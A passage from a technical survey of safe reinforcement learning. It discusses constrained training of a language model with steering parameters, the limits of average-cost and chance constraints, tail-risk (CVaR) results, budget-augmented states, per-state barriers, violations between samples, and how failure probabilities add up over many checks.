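ZO-LBPG's theorem does not guarantee the perfect record it achieved. Chen and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 0.05 per update. Over 2,000 updates these probabilities add up to 100, well above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole run. A 99% guarantee would require confidence intervals about 60% wider. Chen and colleagues also set the smoothness constant to 0.5, based on measurements of curvature along the runs that a learner on a new system would not have. The general formula with Ni and Kamgarpour's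 softmax constants gives about 89.

### A language model with eight trained parameters

For the second test, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained eight added ones, each controlling how strongly a fixed direction shifts the model's internal activations. Four directions came from comparing safe with unsafe responses, and four from comparing more helpful with less helpful ones. When they chose directions from the model's own weights instead, changing the added parameters altered almost every response but barely affected helpfulness or harmlessness.

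Two existing models scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 5. The program turned each score into the votes of 256 simulated judges. Average harmlessness had to be at least 2.25. The starting model exceeded this minimum by 0.89 because the researchers had turned up its four safety directions. Its helpfulness was 2.39. Both constrained methods ran for 300 updates with three random seeds, while the unconstrained run used one seed.

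| Method | Iterates with a negative estimated margin | Smallest estimated margin | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

The primal-dual method's advantage in helpfulness came partly from infeasible iterates. Its feasible iterates averaged 2.86, about 0.12 higher than ZO-LBPG. ZO-LBPG's margin settled at about 0.17. Chen and colleagues attribute this distance from the limit to uncertainty about the margin, so more judgments per update would probably reduce it.

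The margins in the table are estimates with a standard error of about 0.05, so some of the primal-dual method's apparent violations may be noise. The estimate was more than two standard errors below zero in 31.3% of that method's iterates. ZO-LBPG's lowest estimate, 0.025, is too close to zero to exclude a small violation, although a few readings that low would be expected by chance if the true margin stayed near 0.17. For the perturbed models, Chen and colleagues measured only the average margin at each update, so an individual model could have broken the limit unnoticed.

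The test shows that the method can work on text from a real language model, but the conditions favoured it. The simulated judges followed exactly the formula that the learner inverted, and the researchers had built a safe starting model with plenty of margin. Each run also used about 157 million judgments, which would take people more than 430,000 hours at ten seconds each. The limit applies to average harmlessness, so a model that satisfies it may still give some harmful responses.

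### Limits on the finished model and on each response

A developer who needs assurance only about the final model can test it after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a reward model and a cost model, uses them to train the language model, and then checks whether an upper confidence bound on the expected cost is within the limit. This check gives no assurance about the intermediate models. The paper reports safe results with high probability on three language models with 1.5 billion to about 3 billion parameters.

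*BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a language model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it generates text, towards a safe set while the model is answering. It does this without changing the model's parameters. To define the safe set, it trains neural networks as control barrier functions on the hidden states, using examples labelled safe or unsafe. A state counts as safe only if every function is non-negative there. In principle, the method could also protect people who read the responses of a partly trained model. But training changes the hidden states, so a safe set learned from one version of the model may be wrong for the next.

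## Why limits on averages do not protect every moment

The safe-exploration proofs for decision processes and language models guarantee a limit only on an average. Suppose a robot may cause at most 0.1 unsafe events per episode on average, and a learner runs 1,000 policies for ten episodes each. Even if every policy satisfies the limit, the expected number of unsafe events over those 10,000 episodes can be as high as 1,000.

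The "high probability" in such guarantees does not reduce that number. Vignola and colleagues explain that the probability in their guarantee refers to the randomness of learning. With p = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that every policy's expected cost is within the limit, which doesn't mean that 99% of episodes are safe.

An engineer could lower the limit to 0.0001 events per episode, which allows one expected event in the same 10,000 episodes. But the limit can't be zero, because a logarithmic barrier requires the expected number of events to be strictly below the limit, and that number can't be negative. A barrier on an average can therefore make accidents rare but can't rule them out.

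### Limits on the probability of a violation

A **chance constraint** limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. This probability is also an average: each episode counts as 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Methods for expected costs can therefore handle chance constraints, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends its policy updates this way.

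However, this constraint gives the learner little information. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, about 82% of batches of 20 episodes contain none, and those batches provide no evidence of which actions are risky. The paper reports that learning tends to stall under it, possibly for that reason.

Its experiments instead limit the expected number of unsafe time steps per episode, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 1%, but it can be much stricter than limiting the probability directly. For example, if each violation lasts 50 time steps, at most 0.02% of episodes can contain one.

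The substitute worked better in practice with discounting, but discounting weakens the guarantee because later violations count for less. Over 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the proven bound rises from 1% to about 30%.

In simulated walking, a humanoid robot trained this way violated its limits in far fewer episodes than one trained with plain PPO, the standard learning algorithm without constraints. On a squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depends heavily on the task. The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on step size and number of episodes.

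### Limits on tail risk

A chance constraint treats a brief scrape and a long series of collisions alike, while a tail-risk limit accounts for severity. The usual measure of tail risk is **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), which at the 10% level is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. If costs are never negative, CVaR at this level can be up to ten times the overall average, so a limit of 25 on average cost allows a CVaR as high as 250.

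In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured both quantities for policies trained in Safety Gymnasium. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and added up the violations in each episode. The table shows the results for PointGoal1, where a robot must reach a goal among hazards and the cost limit is 25. TRPO is a trust-region method, SAC is an actor-critic method and FOCOPS is a method with simplified constrained updates.

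| Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

Only constrained policy optimisation met the limit on average, but its worst episodes exceeded five times that limit. It also earned very little reward.

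Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods, including limits on tail risk, in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks. As the methods penalized cost more heavily, reward fell towards zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. On a pushing task, another learner, which penalizes the predicted tail cost of each action, had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so almost all of its violations happened in the worst tenth of episodes.

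On locomotion tasks, where the limit is on speed, the same learner kept the CVaR within 25 in every run for three of four robots and still earned high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control the tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were rare or absent in navigation. However, at least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task and none did in any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Most results also come from three training runs, and none of the methods used a logarithmic barrier.

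An episode can exceed the cost limit even when the CVaR is within it. If 99 episodes out of 100 have zero cost and one has a cost of 250, the CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is exactly 25.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A policy can control the total safety cost of each episode better if its input shows how much cost has already accumulated. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state. This budget starts at the limit d and falls by the safety cost of each step. Once it is negative, a large penalty replaces the ordinary task cost at every step. Safety costs are never negative, so a budget that falls below zero can't recover within the episode.

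Suppose two routes to a goal cross, and each stays within a safety budget. One passes through a hazard before the crossing and the other after it. A robot that sees only its position might take the hazardous half of both. If it also sees its remaining budget, it can take the hazard-free half after the crossing.

Sootla and colleagues tested three standard learners with this change on a pendulum, using five training runs and 100 trajectories. With it, every trajectory stayed within the budget, while some trajectories from Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimisation exceeded it. In Safety Gym, a few trajectories exceeded the budget even with the change.

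In theory, an infinite penalty ensures that the optimal policy respects the budget with probability one, if any policy can. Training has to use a finite penalty, which only approximates this guarantee. Each constraint also adds a variable to the state, so learning may need more data. The method gives no protection during training, because the learner has to exceed the budget before it receives the penalty.

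In a 2022 follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues start training with a small budget and raise it gradually. Their experiments suggest that this can reduce violations during training, but they consider it nearly impossible for a learner without a model to avoid violations completely.

### Limits on every state

If a single violation is unacceptable, the limit has to apply to every state. Kushwaha and Biron define a system as safe if it never enters the unsafe set after starting outside it. The barrier must therefore act on the state itself, as in predictive control and control barrier functions. This requires a model of how inputs affect the state and a starting point from which the machine can stay safe. Several physical obstacles remain even when both requirements are met.

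**Unbounded noise.** Suppose the cart from the section on predictive control must not exceed 0.8 metres per second, and wind changes its speed at every step by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The controller corrects the speed ten times a second. If it aims for 0.77, the cart exceeds the limit about once every 74 seconds. Aiming for 0.76 extends this to 53 minutes, and aiming for 0.75 to four days. No target reduces the probability of exceeding the limit to zero, because a normal distribution has no largest value. If the noise can break a limit from any state, no controller can guarantee that the limit holds.

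Many learners explore by adding normally distributed noise to their actions. An engineer can cut off the extreme values, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a wide enough cut-off does not change performance in practice. The remaining actions may still be unsafe near a limit, so a safety filter may have to correct them.

A designer cannot limit the wind, but can assume a largest gust and prove that the controller is safe for any smaller one. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that a larger gust can still leave the controller without a feasible plan, unless a relaxed barrier or similar method allows constraint violations.

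**Violations between samples.** In Kushwaha and Biron's decision process, the state matches the physical state only at sampling instants. Suppose a cart's position must stay below 3 metres and its controller acts only once a second. The cart is at 2.9 metres, moving at 0.8 metres per second, and the controller applies an acceleration of −1.6 metres per second squared until the next sample. The cart reaches 3.1 metres after half a second and is back at 2.9 metres when the next sample is taken, so neither sample records the violation.

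| Time (seconds) | Position (metres) | Speed (metres per second) | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 3.05 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 0 | No |
| 0.75 | 3.05 | −0.4 | No |
| 1 | 2.90 | −0.8 | Yes |

Both measurements are within the limit, but the cart goes 10 centimetres beyond it between them. If the acceleration never exceeds a in either direction and the sampling interval is T, the cart can go at most aT²/8 beyond the higher of the two measured positions. With a = 2 m/s², this is 25 centimetres for sampling every second and 2.5 millimetres for sampling every 0.1 seconds. The engineer can allow for this by moving the limit inwards by that distance, if the bound on acceleration is right.

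Designers also tighten limits to allow for errors in the model's predictions. If the cart's predicted speed can be off by a further 0.02 at each step, a ten-step plan has to end with a speed of at most 0.6 instead of 0.8. After 41 steps, the allowance is 0.82, so the tightened limits exclude every speed, including zero. No starting state is then feasible, even though a cart standing still may be safe. Planning for later corrections can help. If feedback removes half of the accumulated error before each new error arrives, the total never exceeds 0.04, but the controller must keep some of its acceleration in reserve for those corrections.

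A learner that estimates its constraints from episodes faces a similar problem. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that violations stay below a bound that includes the bias of the learner's estimates, and suggests tightening the constraint by that bound. If the limit on the probability of a violation is 1% and the estimate may be off by two percentage points, the tightened limit is negative, so no policy can meet it. The paper has no tight bounds on the biases in its own experiments.

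### Feasible sets in separate pieces

A safe learner may also be unable to reach the best setting. Suppose a motor vibrates dangerously between 1,000 and 2,000 revolutions per minute, runs safely below and above that range, and works best at 2,500. A learner that starts at 500 has to cross the dangerous range to get there.

While its assumptions hold, LB-SGD, the barrier method for noisy measurements, stays in the connected piece of the feasible region where it started. Usmanova and colleagues cap each move so that it uses up at most half of any constraint's margin. The same limit holds for every shorter move in that direction, so the whole line between two successive settings is feasible.

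Removing the barrier would not help. If the learner knows only a Lipschitz constant L, it can conclude from a measured margin s that every setting within s/L is safe. That region has no gaps, so it can't extend across the dangerous range. To reach the safe settings on the other side, the learner needs a second safe starting point there, a model that covers that side, or permission to cross the range quickly and accept a violation. This problem can't arise with convex constraints, because every setting on the line between two feasible settings is also feasible.

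### What the failure probability covers

A learner that checks m constraints at each of T iterations makes mT checks, and noisy measurements can cause any of them to fail. The probability that at least one fails is no larger than the sum of their individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Usmanova and colleagues therefore allow each check a failure probability of p/(mT), which keeps the probability of any failure across the whole run to at most p.

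For 224 constraints, 110 iterations and p = 0.01, each check may fail about once in 2.5 million times. This takes only about 3.2 times as many measurements as checking one constraint once with p = 0.01. But the learner must choose the number of iterations, T, in advance, and the guarantee ends after T iterations. For a run of unknown length, it could allow each check at iteration t a failure probability of p/(mt(t + 1)), where m is the number of constraints. These probabilities add up to no more than p, however long the run lasts.

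The calculation treats the noise level σ and the smoothness constant M as known, but in practice they are often guesses. If the true σ is twice the assumed one, the bound on the expected number of failed checks in the 110-iteration run rises from 0.01 to about 620. The guarantee then no longer holds, although a failed check does not necessarily cause a violation, because the learner uses at most half of its estimated margin.

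Measurements can show that M is too small, for example if the slope of a constraint changes faster between two settings than M allows, but they can't confirm that M is large enough at settings the learner has never tried.

The failure probability p therefore applies only if the constants are right. If an engineer is 90% confident in them, the overall chance of a violation could be as high as 10% plus p. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower that upper limit only from 11% to about 10%, so better evidence about the constants would do more for safety.
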